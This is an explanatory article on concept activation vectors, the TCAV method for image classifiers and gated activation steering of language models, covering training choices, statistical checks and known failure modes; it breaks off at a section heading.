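# Concept activation vectors and gated steering of model behaviour

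## What is a concept activation vector, and what does it mean to gate one?

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that represents a concept a person can name, such as stripes in a photograph or toxicity in a sentence. To find it, researchers collect some inputs that show the concept and some that do not, record the numbers each input produces inside the network, and look for the direction that separates the two groups. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs as a way to find out which concepts an image classifier relies on. Later work used such directions for steering, which means adding the vector to the network's internal numbers, or subtracting it, while the model runs in order to change the output. Gated steering first uses a detector to measure whether the input calls for the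 change, and applies the vector only where it does.

### Layers, activations and tokens

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation, or, in papers on language models, its hidden state. If the list held only two numbers, you could plot each input as a point on a sheet of paper. Real layers produce hundreds or thousands of numbers, so each input becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions, where lengths, angles and directions work as they do on paper. Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta language model used in several steering experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. Image networks often produce a grid of numbers at each layer, which Kim and colleagues unroll into a single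 list.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the model first converts each token into a list of numbers that carries only general, context-free information. Each layer then adds to this list, partly by bringing in information from earlier tokens, and the result is the token's activation at that layer. For example, the activation for "bank" shifts towards the riverside sense if "mud" and "fish" appear earlier in the text. The model uses the last layer's activation to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and samples the next token from them. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the process. Because each token has a separate activation at every layer, steering requires choosing which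 tokens and layers to change. A change at one token can also influence all the tokens that follow.

### From a classifier to a direction

Take an imaginary layer with only two numbers per activation, and run photographs of striped and unstriped things through the network. Suppose that the unstriped photographs land near the point (1, 1) and the striped ones near (2, 2). A linear classifier separates the two clouds with a straight line. It multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight, adds a constant b, and compares the result with a threshold:

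logit = w · h + b

The logit is this raw weighted sum. Logistic regression, the usual choice, converts it into a probability that the photograph shows stripes using the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)), which gives one half when the logit is zero. Suppose training gives w = (3, 4) and b = −10. An unstriped photograph at (1, 1) then gets a logit of −3 and a probability of about 5 per cent, while a striped one at (2, 2) gets a logit of 4 and a probability of about 98 per cent. The boundary is the line where the logit is zero. When the activations have thousands of dimensions, the boundary is a flat surface called a hyperplane, and the arithmetic stays the same. Researchers call a classifier trained on a network's activations a probe.

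The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, on the side of the striped examples. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, write it,

v = w / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so that v itself has length one. In the example ‖w‖ is 5 and v is (0.6, 0.8). A step of length s along v raises the logit by s × ‖w‖, and no other step of the same length raises it as much; a step parallel to the boundary leaves it where it was. Moving the unstriped photograph's activation one unit along v, from (1, 1) to (1.6, 1.8), lifts the logit from −3 to 2 and the probability from 5 to 88 per cent. That is the precise sense in which v points towards "more of the concept": more of whatever separated these examples, at this layer, for this classifier. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images yields a CAV.

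Many later papers replace the classifier with the difference of means, which is the average activation of the concept examples minus the average activation of the other examples. This vector also points from the other examples towards the concept examples, but its direction can differ from the perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Researchers commonly call whichever vector they add to the model's activations a "steering vector".

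### The assumption behind the direction

A classifier can find a boundary even if the network doesn't represent the concept as a direction. Work with CAVs assumes that networks do represent many concepts this way, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Some early support came from arithmetic on word vectors, the lists of numbers that language models assign to words. Subtracting "queen" from "king" gives a vector close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction represented gender. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the hypothesis as a sum, in which an activation is the total of the vectors for all the concepts present, and notes that interpretability work often takes the hypothesis for granted. If this sum fully described activations, steering would be easy to justify, because adding a concept's vector would add the concept and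 subtracting it would remove the concept.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak form, that they represent some features this way. One counterexample to the strong form is that transformer language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is consistent with such cases, but it is hard to refute and does not guarantee that a given concept will be a direction in a given model. Whether linear probes can detect a concept also depends on how the analyst defines it. The survey describes a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes on its internal activations distinguished white pieces from black with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99 per cent when researchers relabelled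 the same pieces as "mine" and "yours". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) accordingly treats the hypothesis as a family of claims rather than a single one.

Steering is also likely to have side effects even where concepts do lie along directions. A network appears to represent more features than a layer has dimensions, and Beckmann and Queloz explain that it can do so only if the directions overlap a little. A push along one direction therefore moves the activation slightly along others. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) write in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* that the precise reason steering works as well as it does is unclear. Their theory is that steering shifts the prior probability the model assigns to a concept.

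### Detecting, testing and steering

A researcher can use a direction in three ways. The first is to detect the concept by feeding an activation to the probe and reading off the logit. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the example of a probe for whether a model's output will be in French. The second is to test whether the model relies on the concept. Kim and colleagues' TCAV method does this by measuring how the model's score for "zebra" would change with a tiny step along the stripes direction. The third is to steer the model by moving the activation far enough along the direction to change the output, then running the remaining layers on the altered activation.

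These uses depend on different facts. A probe can succeed because the information is present in the activation, even if no later layer uses it. A sensitivity test measures how later layers respond, but only to very small changes, and a large push may move the activation to a region where the network behaves differently. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes a theoretical result from Park and colleagues that links measuring a concept to intervening on it, given a suitable way of computing angles. However, the proof covers only the last layer, and much steering is done in the middle of the network.

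### Steering with and without a gate

The basic recipe replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + strength × v

A positive strength pushes towards the concept and a negative one pushes away from it. The same strength can be a large or small push, because the length of v varies and typical activations differ in size between layers and between models. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the average length of unsteered activations at that layer. The push may have no effect if it is too small and can make the text incoherent if it is too large.

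The formula applies the same push to every input, so a model steered towards refusal can also refuse harmless requests. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) steered a small chat model this way. Refusal is the right response when a user requests a story that romanticises suicide, but the model also said it could not provide the information when asked to name two countries that use the euro.

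Gated steering multiplies the push by a number g(h) between 0 and 1:

h′ = h + g(h) × strength × v

When g(h) is 0, the activation is unchanged, and when it is 1, the full shift is applied. A hard gate takes only these two values, while a soft gate can also take values in between. The gate may come from the same classifier that supplied v, as in the method of Zhang and colleagues, or from a separate detector. Lee, Padhi and colleagues use a separate detector, with a condition vector for detecting when to steer (on harmful requests, say) and a behaviour vector for changing the output (to a refusal). Separate vectors make sense here because a request can be harmful without containing any refusal.

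Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, generalise the recipe to any steering rule T, linear or not, by mixing the original and the steered activation:

h′ = (1 − g(h)) × h + g(h) × T(h)

If T(h) is h + strength × v, the mixture reduces to the formula above. Their method uses three sets of examples: a source set showing the behaviour to steer away from, a target set showing the behaviour to steer towards, and a control set that steering should leave alone. For toxicity, the target and control sets can be the same, because ordinary clean text is both the goal and the text to protect. For refusal, they must differ, because the target set would consist of refusals, and a gate trained to protect only refusals would steer every normal answer. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues therefore train the gate to distinguish source from control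 examples, and use the target set only to shape the push.

### Measuring what steering costs

A common measure of damage is perplexity, which is higher the worse a language model predicts a text. A model assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole sequence (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities. A perplexity of 16 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

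Papers use the measure in two ways that are easy to confuse. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) has the steered model predict sentences from Wikipedia, and a rise signals that steering has damaged its general language ability. Zhang and colleagues have a second, unsteered model score the text that the steered model writes. This checks fluency, but dull or repetitive text can easily score well. Neither method checks whether an answer is true, so many papers add a test of knowledge or reasoning.

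Almost any method looks harmless at a low enough strength, so measuring toxicity and perplexity at a single strength reveals little about which method is better. Fereidouni and colleagues instead run each method at many strengths and plot the behaviour against the side effect. The trade-off curve, or Pareto front, shows the smallest side effect reached at each level of behaviour change. A gate is useful if it improves this curve, so that the same drop in toxicity has a smaller side effect. Raj limits the loss of accuracy on standard tests to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then looks for the strength that changes behaviour most within that limit. The permitted strengths include zero, so the best choice can be to leave the model unsteered.

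### From image classifiers to gated language models

Kim and colleagues posted their work on image classifiers in 2017 and published it in 2018. In language models, Turner and colleagues steered with vectors from contrasting prompts in 2023, and Rimsky and colleagues averaged such contrasts over many examples in 2024. Lee, Padhi and colleagues introduced their gate, CAST, the same year. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues applied the classifier-based CAV to text generation in GCAV, which computes a separate strength for each input. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues introduced a soft gate that acts token by token, also in 2025. Work in 2026 has mostly made the control finer. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) lets the strength vary with context, and *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) builds on it with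 learned gates at every layer. Fereidouni and colleagues gate individual neurons, the single numbers within an activation.

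## What did concept activation vectors first show about image classifiers?

When Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs, a common way to explain an image classifier's output was a saliency map, which marks how strongly each pixel affects the class score. Each map covers one photograph, so learning about zebras in general means looking through many maps and guessing what they have in common. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) gives one number for a whole class and any concept the user can illustrate with examples. TCAV does not require retraining the network, and the concept need not be one of the labels the network learned.

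### Computing the score

The user first trains a CAV, v, at one layer, using concept images, such as photographs of striped objects, and random images for comparison. Thirty concept images were enough in some of Kim and colleagues' experiments.

The next step uses photographs of the class itself, here zebras. For each one, Kim and colleagues compute the directional derivative of the zebra score along v:

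S = gradient of the zebra score · v

The zebra score is the network's output for "zebra" before it becomes a probability. Its gradient has one entry for each number in the activation, giving the rate at which the score changes as that number rises. Multiplying the gradient by v, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives S, the score's rate of change per unit of distance as the activation moves towards "stripes".

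The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which S is above zero. Take the imaginary layer with two numbers from the previous section, where v was (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that five zebra photographs have these gradients:

| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra score | S | Above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | yes |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | yes |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | yes |
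| 4 | (0.5, −0.35) | 0.02 | yes |
| 5 | (1, −2) | −1.0 | no |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. A score near 1 means a tiny step towards stripes raises the zebra score for almost every zebra photograph. A score near 0 means it almost never does, and a score near 0.5 means the effect has no consistent sign. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, so image 4 counts as much as image 1 although its sensitivity is a hundred times smaller. A TCAV score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that stripes account for 80 per cent of the decision.

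### Why the score does not predict a large step

S is the slope at the photograph's current activation, and the slope can change as the activation moves along v. Suppose that a step of length t along v changes the zebra score of one photograph by 2t − t². The slope at the start is 2, so the photograph counts as positive. A step of length 1 raises the score by 1, but a step of length 2 leaves it unchanged, and a step of length 3 lowers it by 3. A high TCAV score therefore does not guarantee that a large steering step along the same vector will push the output towards the class.

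The slope stays the same for steps of any length only if every operation after the chosen layer is linear. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Explainability* that TCAV is of little use at such a layer. The gradient there is identical for every image, so S is too, and the TCAV score for a single CAV can only be 0 or 1. They leave these layers out of their tests. TCAV can distinguish one image from another only at layers followed by a nonlinear operation, where the effect of a small step may not predict the effect of a large one.

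### Guarding against meaningless vectors

A CAV trained on random photographs may have a TCAV score far from 0.5 by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random images each time. A meaningful concept should give similar scores in every run.

They then apply a two-sided t-test, which compares how far the average score is from 0.5 with how much the scores vary between runs. They accept a concept as related to the class if a distance that large, in either direction, would be unlikely for a concept with a true average of 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for "unlikely" by the number of tests, so with two tests a threshold of 5 per cent becomes 2.5 per cent. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, some CAVs for dots had a high score for zebras. The procedure removed these, and all the remaining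 CAVs in that layer showed stripes to be the most important texture.

Nicolson and colleagues replace the fixed value of 0.5 with a measured one. They train CAVs to separate one random set from another, then test whether the concept's average score differs from the average for these random CAVs. The random average is often very close to 0.5.

Both versions of the test vary the random images and keep the concept images the same. If every photograph in the striped set showed a shirt, each run would produce a vector that represented shirts as well as stripes, and the scores would agree just as closely. Passing the test shows that a result is repeatable, but the vector may still represent something other than its label.

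### Relative CAVs

Similar concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often give CAVs that point in similar directions. To tell them apart, Kim and colleagues use relative CAVs in many of their experiments, replacing the random images with images of the competing concepts. A relative CAV for stripes, for example, separates striped images from a pool of dotted and meshed ones. Its TCAV score shows how often a small step towards stripes and away from dots and meshes raises the zebra score. A high TCAV score could therefore arise partly because dots lower the zebra score, and stripes may score differently against random images.

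### Findings in GoogLeNet and Inception V3

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and a later network, Inception V3, using concept images from public datasets and an image search engine. As common sense would suggest, red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Other results pointed to bias in the networks. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a racial category was relevant to "ping-pong ball", an association that earlier researchers had noticed but not measured in this way. For "dumbbell", 30 pictures of each concept were enough to show that arms were more important than the other concepts tested. This was consistent with an earlier observation that an image generated to activate a dumbbell neuron included an arm holding the weight.

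The classifiers' accuracy on held-out images roughly indicated where in the network each concept becomes available. The classifiers could recognise colours at every layer, while their accuracy for people and objects rose in the later layers. A concept's influence also varied with depth. Stripes already affected the zebra score in earlier layers, whereas the influence of race on the ping-pong ball score grew stronger towards the output.

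Kim and colleagues ranked images by cosine similarity to a CAV to check what the vector represented. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The three striped images most similar to a "CEO" vector were pinstripes, and the three necktie images most similar to a "model women" vector showed women wearing neckties. The vectors seem to reflect their example images, but the "CEO" vector apparently covers business clothing as well as the job.

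### A test with captions

Agreement with common sense is weak evidence for an explanation method, because nobody knows for certain what GoogLeNet relies on. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test where they could check what a network relied on. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each image. In one version of the dataset the caption was always right, so every cab carried the word "cab". In the others, they replaced some of the captions with random words. They trained four networks with different rates of random captions and tested them on images without captions. A network could only do well on these by classifying from the picture, so one that did badly must have relied on the words.

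TCAV scores for the "image" and "caption" concepts followed these results closely. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the image concept scored high in each. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept rose as the captions became less reliable. The comparison is approximate because removing the captions tests whether the network can classify from the picture alone, and does not measure how much a caption influences the network when it is present.

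Kim and colleagues then recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test whether saliency maps would lead them to the same answers. They used two of the networks, one trained with fully reliable captions and the other with fully random ones, and two types of saliency map. Each participant did six tasks, one for every combination of object class and map type. In each task they looked at four images with their maps and rated, on ten-point scales, how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Participants reached the right answer 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

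This is good evidence that these saliency maps misled people about these networks. But the study did not show participants any TCAV scores, so it did not test whether people would draw better conclusions from TCAV.

### The diabetic retinopathy model

The medical test used a network that grades photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage) for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable condition that can cause blindness. Doctors grade by looking for specific signs, including tiny aneurysms and scars left by laser treatment, and Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts. At level 4, the signs doctors use had high TCAV scores and an unrelated sign had a low one.

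At level 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2 also had a relatively high score. This fits the network's errors, since it often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted the network to give this sign less weight at level 1. TCAV can't make that change, and attempts to correct image classifiers with CAVs came later. The case suggests that the method can help an expert form a hypothesis about an error. It doesn't establish that the aneurysm concept caused the wrong grades. Testing that would require changing the concept's influence and checking whether the grades change.

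### Tampering with the concept images

A CAV depends on a small set of example images, which many people may share and reuse. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that someone who alters those images can change the explanation without touching the network. Their attack changes each pixel value by at most 8 on a 255-point scale, and searches for the changes that bring the image's activation at a chosen layer as close as possible to a target point. To hide a concept's importance, the attacker sets the target to the average activation of unrelated images. To make an irrelevant concept look important, the attacker uses the average activation of images of a relevant concept.

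In the second version, which gave the paper its title, Brown and Kvinge moved the activations of corgi photographs towards those of honeycomb textures. "Corgi" then appeared to be an important concept for the class "honeycomb". The first version made stripes look much less important for zebras. Here they measured the average of S instead of the share of positive values, and it fell from 0.90 to 0.39 in one layer of GoogLeNet. The altered striped images also lowered the scores in two networks of different designs, except in one part of one of them. At one layer, however, the attack barely changed the importance of scales for green snakes.

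Brown and Kvinge repeated each measurement with 70 different sets of random images, and the effect persisted. The retraining that Kim and colleagues recommend therefore doesn't protect against the attack, because the tampered concept images are present in every run. Ordinary random noise also changed the result, though less evenly across layers. Adding it to the striped images cut the average sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.62 in the layer just mentioned, but changed it by less than 0.1 in the other three layers they report. A poor camera or heavy image compression might conceivably have a similar effect without an attacker.

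### Different layers, different answers

Even with clean images, TCAV can give contradictory results at different layers. Nicolson and colleagues show mathematically why CAVs for the same concept at two layers can rarely be equivalent. Two vectors are equivalent if adding the first at the earlier layer has the same effect on every input as adding the second at the later layer. A ReLU, a common operation between layers, replaces negative values with zero. Adding 1 before the ReLU turns 3 into 4, so the output rises by 1, but it turns −3 into −2, so the output stays at 0. No fixed amount added after the ReLU can match both cases. In general, equivalent vectors exist only if the part of the network between the two layers is a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly with each step along the first vector, which is unlikely in practice.

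To see how much this matters, they made a synthetic dataset called Elements, in which each image contains several objects with a known colour, shape and texture. The classes are combinations of these properties, such as "striped triangles", so they knew which concepts an accurate network should use. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" appeared to have a positive influence when measured at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Yet the classifiers could recognise shapes with more than 93 per cent accuracy in every layer tested. In ResNet-50, a network trained on ordinary photographs, stripes appeared to matter for tigers and leopards at a layer near the output but not at earlier layers.

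Layers rarely disagreed completely. Nicolson and colleagues scored the agreement between layers from 0, when half the layers point each way, to 1, when all point the same way. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for a selection of classes and concepts in ResNet-50. But 23 per cent of the combinations on Elements and 14 per cent in ResNet-50 scored 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest. Nicolson and colleagues recommend training CAVs at several layers, because testing only one cannot reveal this disagreement.

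### Entangled concepts and image position

A CAV can also represent more than its label. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on versions of the Elements dataset that differed only in how colours and shapes were combined. When all combinations were equally common, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. They were slightly similar when only triangles could be red, and almost identical when all triangles were red and nothing else was. Concepts that exclude each other often had CAVs with negative similarity, so the vector for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

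This entanglement changes TCAV scores. In the network trained on data where only triangles could be red, "red" had a high score for "striped triangles", even though colour is not part of that class's definition. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score misleading, because the network classified every striped triangle in the test images correctly and so probably did not use redness. That inference is reasonable, but every red object in those images was a triangle, so redness was real evidence for the class, and the network could have given it some weight without making mistakes. They recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts to see whether the similarities are as expected, because a high TCAV score for one concept may be due to an associated concept.

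Position in the image can become part of a CAV in the same way. If the striped objects in the concept images are all on the left, the vector can come to represent "stripes on the left". In a convolutional network, where the activation is a grid, Nicolson and colleagues detect this by measuring the length of the part of the CAV at each grid position. Roughly even lengths across the grid suggest that position doesn't matter, while a concentration on one side shows that it does. They also used position-specific vectors to show that a network's sensitivity to stripes depended on where the stripes were. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", vectors for stripes on the left had high scores, and those for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random vectors.

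### A plausible result that failed the checks

Nicolson and colleagues then applied their checks to a realistic medical case, a ResNet-50 they had trained to recognise the skin cancer melanoma. The concepts included clinical signs, such as irregular streaks and irregular blood vessels, and features that ought to be irrelevant, such as a ruler in the photograph. The TCAV scores looked encouraging at first, because the irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers.

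The classifiers used to make the vectors recognised the clinical signs with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy when the comparison images were random. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Replacing the random images with images that lacked the sign raised accuracy to between 60 and 75 per cent, but vectors with opposite meanings, such as "regular blood vessels" and "irregular blood vessels", were now often more similar to each other than to any other vector. This is probably because the two classifiers shared the same comparison images, so both vectors largely represented "has visible blood vessels". Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores. The classifiers for the ruler were much more accurate, but the ruler's influence on the melanoma score was positive in one layer and negative in another.

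In this case, vectors that did not represent the concepts in their labels could still produce results that were statistically significant, agreed between layers and followed a medically sensible pattern. Together, these features would have persuaded many readers.

### Unstable scores and a proposed repair

Later work has concentrated on the narrower problem of variation in scores between runs. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied how CAVs change when the random images change. They proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV is inversely proportional to the number of random images. Experiments on images, tables, text and combined image-and-text models matched this result. But the variance of the TCAV score often levelled off even as they added more random images.

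Image 4 in the zebra example shows why. Its S is only 0.02, so if a new batch of random images turns the vector slightly, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.55, 0.835), its S becomes about −0.02. The TCAV score then drops from 0.8 to 0.6, even though the other four images keep their signs. More random images make such turns smaller, so the sign eventually stops changing for an image whose true S is 0.02. For an image whose true S is zero, even the smallest error decides the sign, so it stays random however many images are used. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the available random images among several runs and averaging the scores, much as Kim and colleagues had done.

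In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute this advice because it leaves fewer random images for each run, which makes each run's vector noisier and pulls the average score towards 0.5. They prefer to train one CAV on all the images and replace the yes-or-no count with a graded one. In their calibrated version, they divide each image's S by its standard deviation, which is how much S typically varies when the training images change, and use the cumulative normal distribution to convert the result into a number between 0 and 1. An S of zero counts as 0.5, and an S two standard deviations above zero counts as about 0.98. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for every image in the zebra example, the score is about 0.70 with the original vector and 0.69 with the turned one.

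Schnoor and colleagues show that each graded count equals the probability that the true S is positive, if the noise in S is normally distributed and positive and negative values were equally likely beforehand. With another setting, the method gives the same average as separate runs would, with no larger variance. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because averaging over runs helps if one keeps the original count, while pooling the images makes sense once a graded count has removed the jump at zero. Neither approach makes results agree across layers or separates "red" from "triangle", and tampered concept images would distort the results of both.

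For steering, a stable vector matters more than a stable score. To get a stable vector, Wenkmann and Garreau advise using as many random images as possible in a single run and computing the vector as a difference of means.

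## How is the vector trained, and which direction does the training find?

A vector that is the same in every run may still not represent the intended concept. Whether it does depends on the examples, the layer and token their activations are taken from, and the formula that turns the two sets of activations into one direction.

### Choosing the examples

The examples used to train a vector determine which concept it represents. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, using multiple-choice questions with the sycophantic answer appended. The comparison examples are the same questions with the other answer. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and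 Radhakrishnan, 2026) uses instructions instead. It asks the model for its thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and half of the prompts begin with an instruction, for example to play someone who is afraid of marriage. A vector trained on answers reflects how sycophantic text differs from other text, while one trained on instructions reflects how the model responds to being told to play a part.

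Random comparison examples are easier to collect than matched ones. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples, whereas the supply of random photographs is almost unlimited. But the concept examples usually differ from random photographs in several ways at once. If most of the striped photographs show clothing, for example, comparing them with photographs of plain clothing removes that difference, because anything equally common in both sets cancels out. Matching can also remove information the vector needs. If a researcher compares harmful questions about weapons with harmless ones about weapons, the vector will contain little about weapons, which is a problem if the detector should respond to them. Wenkmann and Garreau also cite work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which vectors for the same concept, trained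 on different image collections, had low cosine similarity.

### Labelling the prompt or the output

With a language model, the label can describe either the prompt or the model's output. These labels differ when the model answers a toxic prompt politely. Prompt labels give a vector that separates kinds of request, while output labels give one that separates the internal states that precede different kinds of output. Zhang and colleagues' GCAV has a version for each, GCAV-Input and GCAV-Output. Output labels are closer to what steering is meant to change, but someone has to generate and grade the outputs, and a model that rarely misbehaves will produce few positive examples.

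Instructions raise a similar problem, because an instruction may have little effect on the model in some prompts. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no label with a graded one, the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. A prompt in which the instruction had little influence then gets a low label, even though it contains the instruction. This assumes that attention to the instruction tracks how active the concept is. Davarmanesh and colleagues present this assumption as a heuristic and support it mainly with their steering results.

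### Choosing the layer and the token

Researchers often choose the layer by a rule of thumb. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) say in *Navigating Neural Space* that image networks learn simple concepts such as colours and edges in earlier layers and more abstract ones nearer the output. Zhao and colleagues use layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B because they expect deeper layers to capture complex concepts better. Others try every layer and keep the one that steers best, which takes much more computation. Davarmanesh and colleagues keep the layers where attention to the instruction is higher than expected by chance.

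A researcher must also decide which tokens' activations represent the text. Zhao and colleagues use only the last token's, while some earlier work combines those of all tokens. Averaging over tokens reduces noise if the whole text expresses the concept, but it weakens the signal if only a few tokens do.

The choice can matter a great deal even among neighbouring tokens. A chat model's software adds the same few tokens to the end of every prompt to announce the model's reply. Since these tokens never vary, differences between their activations must come from the text before them. Davarmanesh and colleagues trained vectors for 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B on each of four such tokens, and counted the percentage of concepts towards which they could steer the model:

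| Token | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Academic experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker opening the header | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Marker closing the header | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

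No fixed token works best for every kind of concept. Moving from the opening marker to the closing one cuts the success rate for fears from 74.5 to 10.3 per cent but raises it for moods from 72.5 to 99 per cent. Four tokens and 32 layers allow 4³² combinations, far too many to test, so the last row uses the token that attends most to the instruction at each layer. The full method, which adds the graded labels and the selection of layers, steered about 95 per cent of the concepts. These results come from extracting the vector with a recursive feature machine, a nonlinear method, but Davarmanesh and colleagues saw a similar pattern with logistic regression, linear regression, difference of means and principal components. Steering towards a concept may therefore fail because of the choice of token, even if the model represents the concept well.

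### Perfect separation by chance

Suppose a researcher has 30 concept examples and 30 others, each with an activation h of 4,096 numbers. A linear classifier with weights w and a constant b separates them perfectly if w · h + b equals 1 for every concept example and −1 for every other example. That gives 60 equations with 4,097 unknowns. Unless the activations are related in some special way, these equations have infinitely many solutions, even if the researcher assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the layer represents the concept.

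Accuracy on held-out examples, which are not used in training, is a better test. It stays near 50 per cent when the labels are assigned by coin toss. The held-out set needs to be reasonably large, because a classifier that guesses at random will get at least 15 out of 20 right about 2 per cent of the time, and a researcher who tries 32 layers has many chances to see such a result. If possible, the held-out examples should also come from a different source. If all the toxic sentences come from one website and all the clean ones from another, a classifier that only recognises the website will still score well on held-out examples from the same two sites.

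Good held-out accuracy still leaves the direction partly undetermined. The differences between 60 activations span at most 59 dimensions, so the training examples do not differ in at least 4,037 others. Adding a vector from those other dimensions to w shifts every training logit by the same amount, which a change in b can undo. Regularisation removes this ambiguity by penalising the length of w. A component in those dimensions makes w longer without improving the fit, so the penalised solution has none.

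The researcher can also reduce the number of dimensions, for example by replacing each activation with its coordinates along the ten directions in which activations vary most. The classifier then has only ten weights and a constant, and the chance that it can perfectly separate 60 examples labelled by coin toss falls to about one in seven million, according to a counting formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965. However, the concept may lie in one of the discarded directions, since a direction with little variance can still affect the network's output.

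### Four ways to compute the direction

Let t be 1 for a concept example and −1 for any other, and let λ set the strength of the penalty. Logistic regression chooses the w and b that minimise

average of log(1 + e^(−t(w · h + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

A linear support vector machine (SVM), which Pahde and colleagues describe as the most common choice for CAVs, minimises

average of max(0, 1 − t(w · h + b)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

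An SVM and logistic regression both give a direction perpendicular to a boundary, but they differ in how much each example influences it. In an SVM, an example beyond the margin, with t(w · h + b) above 1, adds nothing to the loss, so the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side determine the direction. In logistic regression, every example has some influence, which shrinks as the example moves further onto the correct side.

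The difference of means needs no optimisation and gives equal weight to every example within a set:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation of the concept examples and μ₋ that of the others. The first principal component is the direction in which the activations vary most. It is the vector v of length one that maximises

average of (v · (h − μ))²

where μ is the average of all the activations. This formula doesn't use the labels, so the researcher needs them afterwards to decide which end of the direction stands for the concept. The component represents the concept only if the concept is the largest source of variation. Some researchers improve the odds by applying the method to differences between matched pairs, in which much of the other variation cancels.

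When the penalty λ is very large, logistic regression and the SVM both give a vector in the direction of the difference of means, provided the two sets have equal numbers of examples. The penalty keeps w so short that every logit is close to zero, so every example has nearly the same influence on w. Two researchers who both report a "logistic regression CAV" may therefore have quite different vectors if one used a much stronger penalty.

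### Why the best separating direction can miss the concept

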